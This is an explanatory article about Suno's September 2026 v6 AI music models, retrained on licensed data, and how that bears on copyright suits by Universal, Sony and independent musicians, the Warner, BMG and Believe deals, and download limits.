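# Suno's rebuilt training data for its v6 music models, and what it means for copyright claims over the earlier models

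## What did Suno change in September 2026?

Suno is an American company whose AI models generate complete songs, with singing and instruments, from a short written description. Four former colleagues from the financial technology firm Kensho founded it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022, as Tianshi writes in *Suno* (2026), a company profile for the investment firm Contrary. More than 100 million people have used the service and over 2 million pay for it, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, and investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June 2026.

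On 9 September 2026 Suno released v6, a new generation of three models, and announced that it was retiring all its earlier models. Shulman (2026), Suno's co-founder and chief executive, wrote in *Introducing v6* that the company had developed the new generation with partners including Warner Music Group, one of the three major record companies; BMG, a German publisher and label; and Believe, a French music distributor. The flagship model, also called v6, is meant to produce polished and reliable results, while v6-wild is less predictable and more varied, for musicians looking for ideas. Both require a paid Pro or Premier subscription. The third model, v6-mini, is faster and open to everyone.

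The release matters for copyright because of the data used to train v6. Suno trained its earlier models, up to and including v5.5, on tens of millions of recordings without licences. Record labels, music publishers, individual artists and collecting societies (bodies that license compositions and collect royalties for many songwriters) have sued the company in several countries. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, a mix of licensed music and user data. Training from scratch means starting from random weights (the numbers inside a model that determine what it produces) instead of continuing from an existing model.

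Universal Music Group and Sony Music, the other two major record companies, have not licensed their music to Suno and are still suing over the earlier models. On 18 September, nine days after the launch, they filed a second suit, arguing that v6 itself still rests on the old infringement. The rebuild therefore raises the questions of whether new training data can reduce Suno's liability for the earlier models and whether the claims over those models extend to the new ones. Much of the answer depends on when somebody copies a recording in the process of making a model.

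### How a music model is made, and where the copies arise

Shulman explained the basic method in Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a podcast interview from before the v6 launch. In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*, Brody declined to give specifics about how v6 works. The technical account below therefore fits the earlier models best, and applies to v6 only if Suno kept the same general design.

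A developer first obtains recordings and stores them on its own machines, which makes the first copy of each one. According to *Music Industry Sues AI Startups*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the record companies argued in 2024 that developers also copy recordings when they prepare the files by cleaning the audio, converting it to other formats and dividing songs into smaller units. Each of these steps can create a new file without replacing the old one.

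The next step is encoding. Digital audio is a long string of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Suno works with 48,000 of them a second, so a three-minute song comes to 8.64 million numbers even in mono. Shulman said the founders at first believed that generating good music was a couple of orders of magnitude out of reach, until a very efficient way to compress audio changed their minds. In systems of this kind, an encoder turns the wave into a far shorter sequence of codes, and a decoder turns codes back into sound. The encoded song is arguably another copy, as an MP3 is of a CD track, because the decoder can recover something close to the original from it.

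Suno does not build music theory into its models. It gives them no list of the twelve notes of Western music and no catalogue of instruments, because Shulman thought such knowledge would limit what they could produce. It follows, though he did not say so, that anything a model can do with harmony or a singing voice must come from the audio in its training data.

The training itself adjusts the weights. Suno's models are autoregressive, meaning that they build a song piece by piece and predict each piece from those before it. (The main alternative, diffusion, starts from noise and refines a whole clip at once. Shulman said that Suno chose autoregression because it could produce full songs, at the price of less crisp sound.) Call the codes for one recording z₁ to z_N, and call its lyrics and style description c. In the standard form of the method, the training program computes a loss:

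L = −Σ log p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, c)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the code that came next in the recording. The loss is large when those probabilities are low, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this across the whole collection, typically in several passes. Each pass makes further, very short-lived copies of the encoded recordings in the processors' memory. The US copyright statute counts something as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration", so a plaintiff can more easily base a claim on the stored files.

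Training produces a set of weights rather than a library of songs, but a model can memorise passages, especially from recordings that recur often in its data, and reproduce them on request. Lawyers disagree about whether weights that can do this are themselves a copy of the recording.

The last stage is tuning on user preferences. Suno generates two versions of a song for each request and collects signals about which one the user prefers. Shulman said that the company feeds this data back into its models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards outputs that score well. This stage need not copy any commercial recording, because the model generates the versions being compared. But the versions that users compared before September 2026 came from the earlier models, and Axios reports that Suno built technical and preference learnings from those models into v6. So even if Suno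 started v6 from random weights, it may still have carried something over from the earlier models.

### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song normally has two copyrights. The composition copyright covers the melody and lyrics and usually belongs to a songwriter or music publisher. The sound recording copyright covers one recorded performance and usually belongs to a record label.

Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" illustrates how the copyright in a composition is separate from the copyright in a recording of it. The record companies used the song as an example in their complaint against Suno. Suno replied that countless other recorded versions exist, all based on a composition that belongs to BMG Rights Management and a company named Music Services, according to Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*. Neither owner was a plaintiff. A band that records its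 own cover uses the composition and needs permission for that, but it does not copy Berry's recording.

Section 114 of the US copyright statute limits the copyright in a recording to the actual recorded sounds, so someone who recreates those sounds independently does not infringe it, however close the imitation. If a generated song merely resembles a label's record, the label therefore has a weak claim under the recording copyright. A publisher whose melody or lyrics appear in the same song may still have a good claim under the composition copyright.

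Universal Music Group (2024) told the US Copyright Office in a letter that models meant to sound like real recorded music train on sound recordings and on the compositions embodied in them. Saving one audio file copies both, and the copyrights in the two often have different owners, so a licence from a record label does not necessarily cover the songwriter's rights. This applies to licensed training data as much as to unlicensed data.

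### Claims about training and claims about outputs

In a claim about training copies, the plaintiff has to show that the developer copied a protected work without permission while building the model, but not that any user ever generated a song resembling it. The evidence includes download records and training files. In a claim about outputs, the plaintiff compares the audio, lyrics and transcribed melodies of a generated song with those of a protected one, and argues that the generated song reproduces part of the protected one.

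The major record companies' 2024 case against Suno focused on how the company trained its models. Suno's lawyers said this focus would "prove fatal to Plaintiffs' claims", Rolling Stone India reported. They relied on fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Suno told the court that copying a protected work is fair use when it happens inside "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" and serves to create a new product that does not itself infringe (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2024). Udio, a rival that the labels sued at the same time, made a similar argument. Both companies described the training files as intermediate copies "never seen or heard by anyone", according to Music Business Worldwide's *As Suno and Udio admit training AI with unlicensed music*.

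The labels answered that developing an AI product from protected recordings requires permission, like any other copying. They added that fair use exists to promote human expression, whereas Suno offers imitative machine-generated music. Suno therefore treats harmless outputs as a strong reason to excuse the copying, while the labels hold that the copying needs a licence regardless of the outputs.

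Other plaintiffs, independent musicians in the proposed class action Justice v. Suno, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that Suno copied vast amounts of music from online platforms and that the tracks it generates mimic the sound, style and even the voices of real artists. The second allegation is harder to pursue under copyright law alone, because copyright protects particular works, not styles.

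These distinctions limit how much v6 can help Suno. If the copying behind the earlier models was unlawful when Suno did it, using licensed data in 2026 does not make it lawful, though the licences may still enter the arguments about fair use or money. Claims about outputs can accumulate for as long as a model runs, and switching the model off stops new ones from arising. A replacement is also less likely to reproduce a recording that was never in its training data. Suno can also control outputs with filters, which can work on a model regardless of its training data. Brody told Axios that Suno still blocks users from directly requesting a song in the likeness of a known artist or song.

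### The earlier models and their retirement

Suno released two or three models a year. The exact dates below come from Suno's blog posts and its *Introducing v5* (2025), and most of the months and seasons come from its help pages.

- Mid-2023: a beta version, available through a bot on the chat platform Discord
- Autumn 2023: v2, with songs of up to 80 seconds
- 21 March 2024: v3, with two-minute songs
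- Summer 2024: v3.5, with songs of up to four minutes
- 19 November 2024: v4
- 1 May 2025: v4.5, with songs of up to eight minutes
- July 2025: v4.5+, with tools for adding vocals or instruments
- 23 September 2025: v5
- 26 March 2026: v5.5
- 9 September 2026: v6, v6-wild and v6-mini

The major record companies sued Suno in June 2024, so it released v4 and every later model while that case was pending. Suno settled with Warner in November 2025 and committed to launching licensed models and retiring its existing ones, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026). More surprisingly, it released v5.5, another model of the old generation, four months later. In May 2026 it was still offering paying users six models, from v3.5 to v5.5, by Tianshi's count. Suno retired the old models, as it had agreed with Warner to do, about nine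 and a half months after the settlement.

Shulman wrote that Suno would retire its previous models "as v6 rolls out", which could have meant days or months, but Brody told Music Business Worldwide that they would go the same day. Brody's account appears to be right, or nearly so. By 10 September, Suno's *v6 FAQ* said that all models before v6 "have been retired", and its guide to the release, *What's new in v6?*, shows only the three v6 variants in the model menu.

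Users could not keep the old models running, because the models ran remotely and Suno never released the weights. Some companies resell access to Suno to software developers. The sample code in Apiframe's *Suno API* requests v4.5+ by name, but such a request can presumably reach only models that Suno still operates.

All the songs that users had made with the earlier models stayed in their libraries, and users could still play and share them. They could also use v6 to remaster those songs, make cover versions of them or continue working on them, so a v6 song can still start from an old model's output. Custom models, which subscribers had made by tuning v5.5 on their own tracks, moved over to v6 automatically.

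Suno used the word "retired" for all this. The company did not say in the announcement or the FAQ whether it had deleted the old weights or the recordings it used to train them.

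## What were the earlier models trained on, and how is it known?

Suno's policy is to keep its training data confidential, and it has never published a list of the recordings used to train the earlier models. Most of what outsiders know comes from the 2024 case, in which Suno first conceded the size of the collection and later let Universal and Sony search it.

### Remarks before the lawsuit

Suno's founders said little in public about their training data. In August 2023, a few weeks after the beta version came out, a co-founder wrote on Discord that Suno trained on a "mix of proprietary and public data". Another co-founder told Bloomberg in May 2024 that its practices were "fairly in line with what other people are doing". Universal and Sony quote both remarks in their *First Amended Complaint* of August 2026, which has the same title as the independent musicians' complaint in Justice v.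 Suno. When Bloomberg asked for specifics, Suno said only that it had used publicly available data from the internet, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Startup Suno Says Music Industry Suit Aims to Stifle Competition* (2024). Almost every commercial recording is on the internet somewhere, so that answer ruled out very little.

Antonio Rodriguez of the venture capital firm Matrix Partners, an early investor in Suno, told Rolling Stone in March 2024 that he probably would not have invested if the company had started with record label deals. His remark is good evidence that Suno began without licences from the labels, though he did not say what music it had used.

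On 25 April 2024 the labels asked Suno for a complete list of its training material. Suno refused, called the information confidential and argued that training was fair use. The labels treat the fair use argument as a concession, because a company needs that defence only if it has copied something. That goes a little too far, since defendants often raise a defence without conceding the facts. Still, Suno did not claim to have trained on other music instead. Suno (2026) later explained in a court brief that the labels' trade body, the RIAA, had not promised to keep such a list from Suno's competitors.

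### Tests with targeted prompts

The labels therefore looked for traces of their recordings in the models' outputs. They prompted the models with a famous record's original lyrics and a description of its decade, genre and type of singer, sometimes naming the artist. Then they transcribed the melody of the output, put the original into the same key and marked every note that matched in pitch, rhythm or both. They got 29 outputs resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", ten resembling Bill Haley's "Rock Around the Clock" and six resembling B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone". In another ten, the singer jumped to a higher note on the word "great", much as Jerry Lee Lewis does in "Great Balls of Fire".

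The labels argued that such similarities were possible only if Suno had copied their recordings. But a model could have learned the notes and words from anyone's recording of the song, and Spotify alone has hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode", as Suno (2024) pointed out in its answer to the original complaint. The tests are therefore decent evidence that Suno trained on some version of each song, but much weaker evidence that it trained on the label's recording, which is what matters for the sound recording copyright.

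Producer tags are stronger evidence that Suno trained on original recordings. A tag is a short, distinctive sound that a producer puts into recordings as a signature. One Suno output, "Rains of Castamere", opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt did not name the producer. A band recording a cover version would be unlikely to copy the tag, so the model very probably learned it from the producer's own recordings. But nobody can tell from the tag which of those recordings Suno used, or which company owns them.

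The labels acknowledged that their method worked only sometimes. Suno might still have trained on a song that a prompt failed to reproduce, and the labels could not test millions of recordings this way. They drew up a list of 560 recordings for the 2024 case from their tests and from soundalikes reported in the press. They called the list illustrative and said they would extend it later. They used the outputs only as evidence of copying and did not claim that the outputs themselves infringed their rights.

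### What Suno admitted

In its answer of 1 August 2024, Suno stopped contesting, in general terms, that it had trained on the labels' recordings. It told the court that its model had learned from tens of millions of recordings, and that the labels "presumably" owned the rights to some of them. It described the data as "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet, along with text descriptions, and said that it had respected paywalls and password protections. Its lawyers wrote that the labels could examine the data in due course, but that the real dispute was whether the law permits such copying, not a "whodunnit".

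An admission in a formal answer generally binds the party that makes it, so the labels no longer have to prove that Suno trained on recorded music at enormous scale. But because Suno used the word "presumably", it conceded only that the data probably included some of the labels' recordings. It did not admit that the data included any particular recording, or that the labels own the recordings on their list. In May 2026, the labels overstated the admission when they told the court that Suno had admitted training on tens of millions of recordings owned by the labels. Suno correctly objected that the figure referred to the whole collection.

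In its answer to the amended complaint on 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) repeated the figure and said the recordings came from publicly available sources. It also admitted taking audio from YouTube, whereas its first answer had named no source, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* noted. Suno still said it lacked the knowledge to confirm who owned the recordings on the labels' list.

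Suno has also tried to keep the exact number of training files secret, saying that disclosure would harm it competitively. The labels opposed this in June 2026, arguing that a slightly more precise count could not hurt a company that had already admitted to tens of millions of files, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit*. Elsewhere the labels mentioned analysing petabytes of data, which is consistent with Suno's figure. A three-minute stereo song stored uncompressed at 48,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample takes up about 35 megabytes, so 30 million of them would fill roughly one petabyte.

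### How the labels searched the data

The labels first inspected the training data on 15 April 2025, almost ten months after suing, in a secure room at the offices of Suno's lawyers. They could not check tens of millions of files by ear, so they proposed using Audible Magic, a commercial service that identifies recordings by their audio fingerprints.

An audio fingerprint is a compact summary of how a recording sounds. Audible Magic's own algorithm is proprietary, but a common design works as follows. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures the energy E of each slice in a few dozen frequency bands. For slice n and band m, it then stores a single bit:

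b(n, m) = 1 if [E(n, m) − E(n, m+1)] − [E(n−1, m) − E(n−1, m+1)] > 0, and otherwise 0

The bit records whether the difference in energy between two neighbouring bands rose or fell from one slice to the next. Changing the volume does not alter the bits, and MP3 compression flips only some of them. To identify an unknown file, the program compares its bits with those of known recordings. Unrelated recordings agree on about half their bits by chance. If the agreement is far higher over several seconds, the program reports a match. A cover version has a different voice, instruments and timing, so it normally does not match the original. Fingerprinting can therefore distinguish one recording of "Johnny B. Goode" from another, which the prompt tests could not do.

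*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026), filed by UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment, gives the labels' account of the search. In November 2025, their experts began making a fingerprint of every audio file in the training data, which took two full weeks in the secure room. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic to be compared with its database, to which the labels routinely supply their recordings. For each match they received the artist, the title, the company that had delivered the recording to Audible Magic, and the International Standard Recording Code (ISRC), which identifies a single recording. The comparison ended on 2 January 2026, and the labels reported matches to "millions" of recordings that affiliates of Universal or Sony had delivered.

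Suno agreed to the fingerprinting in June 2025 but withdrew its consent in July because the two sides had not settled how Audible Magic would handle the fingerprints. Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson suggested running only a sample, and the parties reached an agreement in October. Suno also objected to the labels learning which of their competitors' recordings were in the data, so the experts anonymised those matches. The search therefore did not show the labels how much of the collection came from independent labels or from musicians who release their own work.

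### What a match proves

A match is strong evidence that a file in Suno's training data contains a particular recording. Suno can't easily dismiss the technology, because it announced in October 2024 that it would use Audible Magic to screen the audio its users upload.

Audible Magic's records identify the company that submitted a recording, which may not be the company that owns the copyright. Suno therefore describes the results only as recordings that, according to Audible Magic, a Universal or Sony affiliate had submitted. This caution is reasonable, because Sony had to remove recordings from its list when its American rights in them had clearly expired.

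A match also does not show how Suno obtained the file or which of its models it trained on that file. The experts took the fingerprints in November 2025, so the fingerprints cannot cover anything Suno collected later for v5.5, which came out in March 2026. The number of matches is an imperfect count of songs, because labels often release the same recording on an album and again on compilations, and a database may list it more than once. A recording that nobody has delivered to Audible Magic produces no match, even if Suno used it.

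### From 560 recordings to 60,202

The labels must prove that they own a valid copyright in every recording in a lawsuit and that Suno copied it, so they had to connect the matches to their own paperwork. Sony gathered its registration certificates, looked up each registered recording's ISRC and compared these codes by hand with the match results. Universal began with recordings from its earlier lawsuits and pre-1972 recordings it had already listed with the US Copyright Office, and it looked for artists whose complete discographies it could include. By May 2026 the two companies had a list of 61,026 recordings, which they called a small fraction of what they had found. The list is not a random sample of Suno's training data, because they chose the recordings partly by the state of the paperwork and partly by artist.

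On 21 May 2026 the labels asked the court for permission to add these recordings to the 2024 case. Adding them would have made the list more than a hundred times longer and raised the possible damages accordingly.

Suno opposed the request on 4 June, mainly because of the labels' delay. It said they had taken months to work out how to use Audible Magic, then waited four more months after receiving the results. By then, fact discovery, the stage in which each side hands over evidence and questions witnesses, was about to close.

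Suno also objected to the amount of evidence that 61,026 recordings would require. The labels' rights depend on contracts with thousands of artists, and many of those contracts are probably decades old. Suno wanted to see them, along with royalty and listening figures for each recording. For the original list, the labels had agreed to supply those figures from eleven streaming and social media services. Suno called proof of ownership more than a "box-ticking exercise" and cited what discovery on the first 560 works had turned up, but the details are blacked out in the public copy of its brief. Suno wrote that the labels should file a separate case if they wanted to sue over more recordings.

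The labels had answered most of this in advance. They blamed the delay on Suno, which had always been best placed to know what its data contained and had refused to disclose it. They argued that adding the new recordings introduced no new legal theory and required no further evidence from Suno. They also said that if Suno wanted a quick ruling on fair use, the judge could decide that first and leave the ownership of the added recordings for later. Suno replied that the judge would then be ruling on recordings that the labels might not own, and that the court had already rejected a similar plan in October 2024.

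Both sides contributed to the delay. Suno held up the fingerprinting for several months. The labels said they spent the next four months checking their rights. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement to the court that they systematically made sure the recordings they sent to Audible Magic were the same ones they had deposited with the Copyright Office.

A New York ruling in a case against Udio helped Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that on 29 June Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to that case. On 18 August Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV, who is hearing the 2024 case against Suno, refused a similar request from the labels. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026) reports that, with fact discovery nearly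 over and motions on fair use approaching, he thought a second, parallel lawsuit was the less unappealing of two options. His reasons concerned case management, not whether Suno had copied the recordings.

Universal and Sony filed the September 2026 case a month later. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), it lists 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than the labels had proposed in May. Nine Sony affiliates joined as plaintiffs, presumably because they hold the rights to some of the recordings. The court assigned this case to Judge Saylor as well.

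### Where the two cases stand

No court has yet found that Suno copied any particular recording, or ruled on whether its training was lawful. Suno itself admitted the figure of tens of millions. The labels say match results show that the data included millions of Universal and Sony recordings, but the public cannot inspect those results.

Suno answered the second complaint on 20 October. It admitted showing its models "millions" of recordings but said it did not know whether the labels owned the 60,202 on the new list, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno had used both "millions" and "tens of millions" in its September answer in the first case, so it probably did not mean to retract the larger figure by saying only "millions" in October.

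In the 2024 case, the deadline for dispositive motions, which ask the judge to decide claims without a trial, has slipped repeatedly. In January 2025 it was 5 December 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor IV issues scheduling order in UMG Recordings v. Suno* (2025). By March 2026 it was 8 January 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026). By the summer it had moved to 9 April 2027, with fact discovery due to close on 30 September 2026.

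Judge Saylor postponed those dates too. In late October Suno was still trying to make Apple, which is not a party to the case, give evidence about its talks with the labels, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026). On 30 October the judge extended fact discovery on the YouTube circumvention claim to 20 November 2026, made the first expert reports due on 28 January 2027 and moved the deadline for dispositive motions to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Each side then needs time to reply, so a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

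On the same day, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the September 2026 case until he rules on those motions in the first case. Suno had told the labels in June to bring a separate lawsuit, but it now argued that the two cases shared the same claims, facts and defences. Judge Saylor had said in August that he could pause a parallel case in this way. The request appears to be still pending. If he grants it, the labels will probably not have to prove their ownership of the 60,202 recordings until after the fair use ruling. That is roughly the order the labels proposed in May, which Suno opposed.

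## What did Warner, BMG and Believe agree to, and which past claims did that end?

Warner Music Group sued Suno in 2024 alongside Universal and Sony, then settled on 25 November 2025 and became the first major record company to license it. BMG followed on 12 August 2026 and Believe on 8 September, the day before v6 came out. None of the three has published its contract, so outsiders know about the terms only from announcements and from what executives have told investors and reporters.

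### Warner's settlement

Suno and Warner Music Group announced their deal in a joint press release (Warner Music Group, 2025). Suno committed to licensed models and agreed to retire its old ones and restrict downloads. It also bought Songkick, a concert-discovery service, from Warner as part of the partnership.

Suno therefore rebuilt its training data partly to meet an obligation to Warner. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) reports that the settlement required Suno to build the new model with labels and on fully licensed material. Suno also had a commercial motive. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that training without Universal's or Sony's music was part of making the industry more comfortable with the company.

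The companies gave no date for retiring the old models, saying only that it would happen when the new ones launched. Suno therefore broke no public promise by releasing v5.5 in March 2026. Warner presumably also agreed not to sue over the old models in the meantime, since it knew they would keep running for months.

The two companies said much less about what Warner had licensed. Shulman (2025), in *A new chapter in music creation*, promised models built with "high-quality licensed music", and Brody later said Warner had worked out which music to hand over for training. Warner owns record labels and a publisher, Warner Chappell, which has more than a million copyrights in compositions. When Warner settled with Udio a few days earlier, the companies said the deal covered both recorded music and publishing (Bloomberg Government, *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio*, 2025).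 The press release about Suno includes no such statement. The Suno deal probably covers compositions too, because Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that songwriters would share in the revenue.

Warner's artists and songwriters can choose whether Suno's users may use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated songs. Neither Warner nor Suno has said that artists and songwriters can keep their work out of the training data. Depending on the contract, a label that owns a recording can often license it without asking the performer, so a singer who refuses all of these uses may still have recordings in v6's training data.

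Kyncl described the choice more narrowly on an earnings call in February 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's revenue opportunity, $1.65bn M&A spending power, and TikTok*, he mentioned name, image, likeness and voice, but not compositions. He may have been summarising loosely, but a songwriter who does not perform would want to know whether the choice in the contract covers compositions.

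Warner and Suno have not disclosed the list of recordings, the length of the licence, Warner's share of revenue or any payment for past use. Music Business Worldwide says in *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal, as UMG and Sony press on* that Warner also received shares in Suno, but attributes this only to what it has heard. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in the month of the settlement and at more than twice that the following June, so a stake acquired at the earlier price would have roughly doubled on paper.

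### The download limits

Suno took until August 2026 to put numbers on the download restrictions. In Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), the company set the following limits from 3 September:

- Free accounts: seven downloads in total, for personal use only
- Pro: 20 downloads a month
- Premier: 60 downloads a month

Subscribers can pay for more. The limits also apply to songs that users made before September. Suno had said in November that free users would not be able to download their songs at all, so these limits are slightly more generous to them than it had announced.

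Paying subscribers must now use a download on a song before releasing, selling or licensing it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal, download caps*. Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio, the company's production software, have no download limit.

Suno said the limits would make it harder for bad actors to export music in bulk. They probably hinder someone who uploads thousands of songs from one account, but they can do little to reduce the total number of songs exported. If each of Suno's 2 million subscribers had the cheaper Pro plan, together they could still download 40 million songs a month. The streaming service Deezer said in January 2026 that it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day from all sources, which is less than 2 million a month.

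### How a release of past claims works

A release is a contract term in which one party gives up claims it already has against another, usually for money or some other benefit. The parties define whose claims end, what conduct the release covers and up to what date. A party that has already sued also withdraws its case, normally "with prejudice", meaning it cannot bring the same claims again.

A licence permits future use, while a release gives up claims over past copying, and a rightsholder can grant either without the other. For example, a label could license a new model and keep the right to sue over an old one.

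A release binds the company that signs it and those it has authority to sign for, typically its subsidiaries. Warner could end its own claims over the earlier models, but not those of Universal or Sony, which own different recordings. It also could not give up rights its artists hold personally, such as a singer's right to control the commercial use of her voice, unless the singer had given Warner that power. Because Warner settled before any ruling, its deal did not decide whether the training was lawful, though both sides may cite the licences when they argue about fair use.

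Co-writers of a song often have different publishers, each of which controls a share of the composition. In Davis v. Blige (2007), a federal appeals court in New York held that one co-owner of a song cannot defeat another co-owner's existing infringement claim by granting a backdated licence. The decision does not bind the Massachusetts court hearing the cases against Suno, but if that court followed it, Suno would need a release from every co-owner of a song to end all past infringement claims over that song.

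It is fairly clear that Warner gave up its claims over recordings, because the 2024 case was about recordings and the companies said they had settled it. It is less certain whether Warner Chappell, Warner's publisher, gave up its claims too, because the companies said nothing specific about past use of its compositions. The contract probably covers both, since it would be odd for Suno to pay to settle with Warner's labels and leave the publisher free to sue, but the public statements don't confirm this.

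### BMG's deal and past training

BMG never sued Suno. According to *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026), published by BMG's parent company, Bertelsmann, the two companies' deal covers recordings and compositions, protects and pays the artists and songwriters who choose to participate, and settles "prior use of BMG recordings and publishing works".

In *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal*, MusicRadar interpreted this to mean that BMG's artists would be compensated for both past and future training. The claim about past training goes further than the announcement. BMG said that it had settled prior use, but it did not mention training by name or say that it would pass the proceeds on to artists. The deal very probably does cover past training, because training is the most obvious way Suno had used BMG's music before August 2026, and a settlement that left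 it out would have been worth little to Suno.

BMG's settlement probably also covers Suno's past use of music by artists who don't participate. BMG limited future protection and payment to artists who choose to take part, but described the settlement as covering its recordings and publishing works without that condition. BMG may therefore have settled the claim over the earlier models even for artists who refuse to join, at least where it owned the copyright or had authority to settle.

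One such deal may end very little of the overall dispute, as Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" shows. If the settlement covers the song, BMG has no further claim over Suno's past use of the composition. But Music Services, which co-owns the composition, and the label that owns Berry's recording keep any claims they have.

BMG has not said which of its artists joined, what Suno paid for past use of its music, or what share of revenue BMG receives. Artists who participate may be agreeing to training, to later products built around them, or to both. MusicRadar took BMG's statement to mean that Suno gets only the music of artists who choose to participate. If so, BMG's artists have more control over training than Warner's appear to.

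### Believe and TuneCore

Believe distributes music for independent artists and labels, and its subsidiary TuneCore does the same for artists who release their own work. In April 2026 Believe began blocking songs made on unlicensed AI services. It called these services "pirate studios" and counted Suno among them. Its chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said at the time that music made on the models Suno had already trained was illegal and would stay so for the foreseeable future, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026).

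Four months later Believe (2026) announced a partnership covering "participating repertoire" from both services. Music from participating artists and labels would go into Suno's new models, and those artists and labels could separately opt in to new licensed products. Believe promised to compensate artists who consent. It told Music Business Worldwide that the deal was global.

In return, songs made with Suno's new models became eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore. The companies did not extend this to songs from the earlier models, and they did not say whether an old song remastered with v6 would qualify.

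Neither Suno nor Believe mentioned past use. In *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, Shulman (2026) acknowledged that Believe had refused to distribute music from Suno's earlier models, but did not say the companies had settled anything about how Suno trained them. BMG had announced such a settlement only four weeks earlier, so the omission is reasonable evidence that Believe did not release Suno from past claims. The agreement could contain an unpublished release, but Believe often lacks the power to give up claims for the people whose music it distributes. Artists who distribute their own work through TuneCore generally keep their copyrights, and an agreement to deliver songs to Spotify does not by itself let the distributor settle their lawsuits.

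Believe and Suno referred to "music" without saying whether they meant recordings, compositions or both. An artist who has recorded a cover, for instance, cannot license the songwriter's composition for training. The companies have not disclosed how artists agree to training, how many have agreed or what they earn. They also have not explained the "training protections" they mentioned for participants.

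Independent musicians who reached no agreement with Suno can still sue over the earlier models. In Justice v. Suno, the district court refused to dismiss the musicians' copyright claims (Loeb & Loeb, *Justice v. Suno, Inc*, 2026).

### The revenue share and what reaches artists

Brody said Suno would share part of its revenue with its partners from the day v6 launched, and that the partners would decide how to distribute it. He declined to tell Axios the financial terms.

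Warner's Robert Kyncl told a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026 that news publishers were licensing their work to AI companies for flat fees, whereas Warner's AI deals were all variable, with a share of the revenue from outputs. Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more* reports his reasoning that news loses its value within a day but a song can earn money for a century, so Warner wants its income to grow with its partners'. This arrangement also gives Warner a stake in Suno's success, because Warner earns less if Suno's subscribers leave.

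The money involved is modest so far compared with Warner's revenue. Suno reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million in February 2026, while Warner took in about $1.86 billion in the three months to June. At those rates, Suno's entire revenue would be about 4% of Warner's, and Warner gets only an undisclosed part of it. Kyncl nevertheless expects Warner's AI deals with Suno, Udio, Stability AI and Klay to add materially to the growth of its subscription streaming revenue in the financial year that began on 1 October, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* (2026).

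How much a Warner artist receives depends on Suno's revenue, the percentage of it that Suno pays Warner, how Warner divides that money among its recordings and songs, and the artist's own contract. Only Suno's revenue, $300 million a year, is public. Each percentage point of it is worth $3 million a year. Kyncl says Warner manages well over a million songs, so an even split would bring each song less than $3 a year per percentage point, before Warner took its cut. Warner has not said it will split the money evenly, and famous songs would probably receive much more.

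Kyncl would like to pay by attribution, which means paying for the specific works a user drew on to make a new song. That is feasible when a fan remixes a known track. It is much harder for an ordinary v6 song, which Brody calls an "original creation", because the model learned from its whole collection and the user chose no particular work. Warner therefore needs another rule for most of what Suno now produces.

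MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* found that neither Warner nor BMG had disclosed what individual creators would receive or exactly how they would be paid. Suno has promised further payments to artists who join its planned products built around individual performers. Those products did not exist at launch, and The Next Web noted that they had no payment structure yet.

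The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued the parent companies of Warner and Universal in New York on 5 June 2026. In its *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, the union alleged that the companies had licensed its members' recordings to AI companies without paying or crediting the musicians, and had refused to disclose which ones. In July, its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* replaced Warner's parent company as a defendant with two Warner labels, Warner Records and Atlantic. The claim against Universal concerns Udio, since Universal has no deal with Suno.

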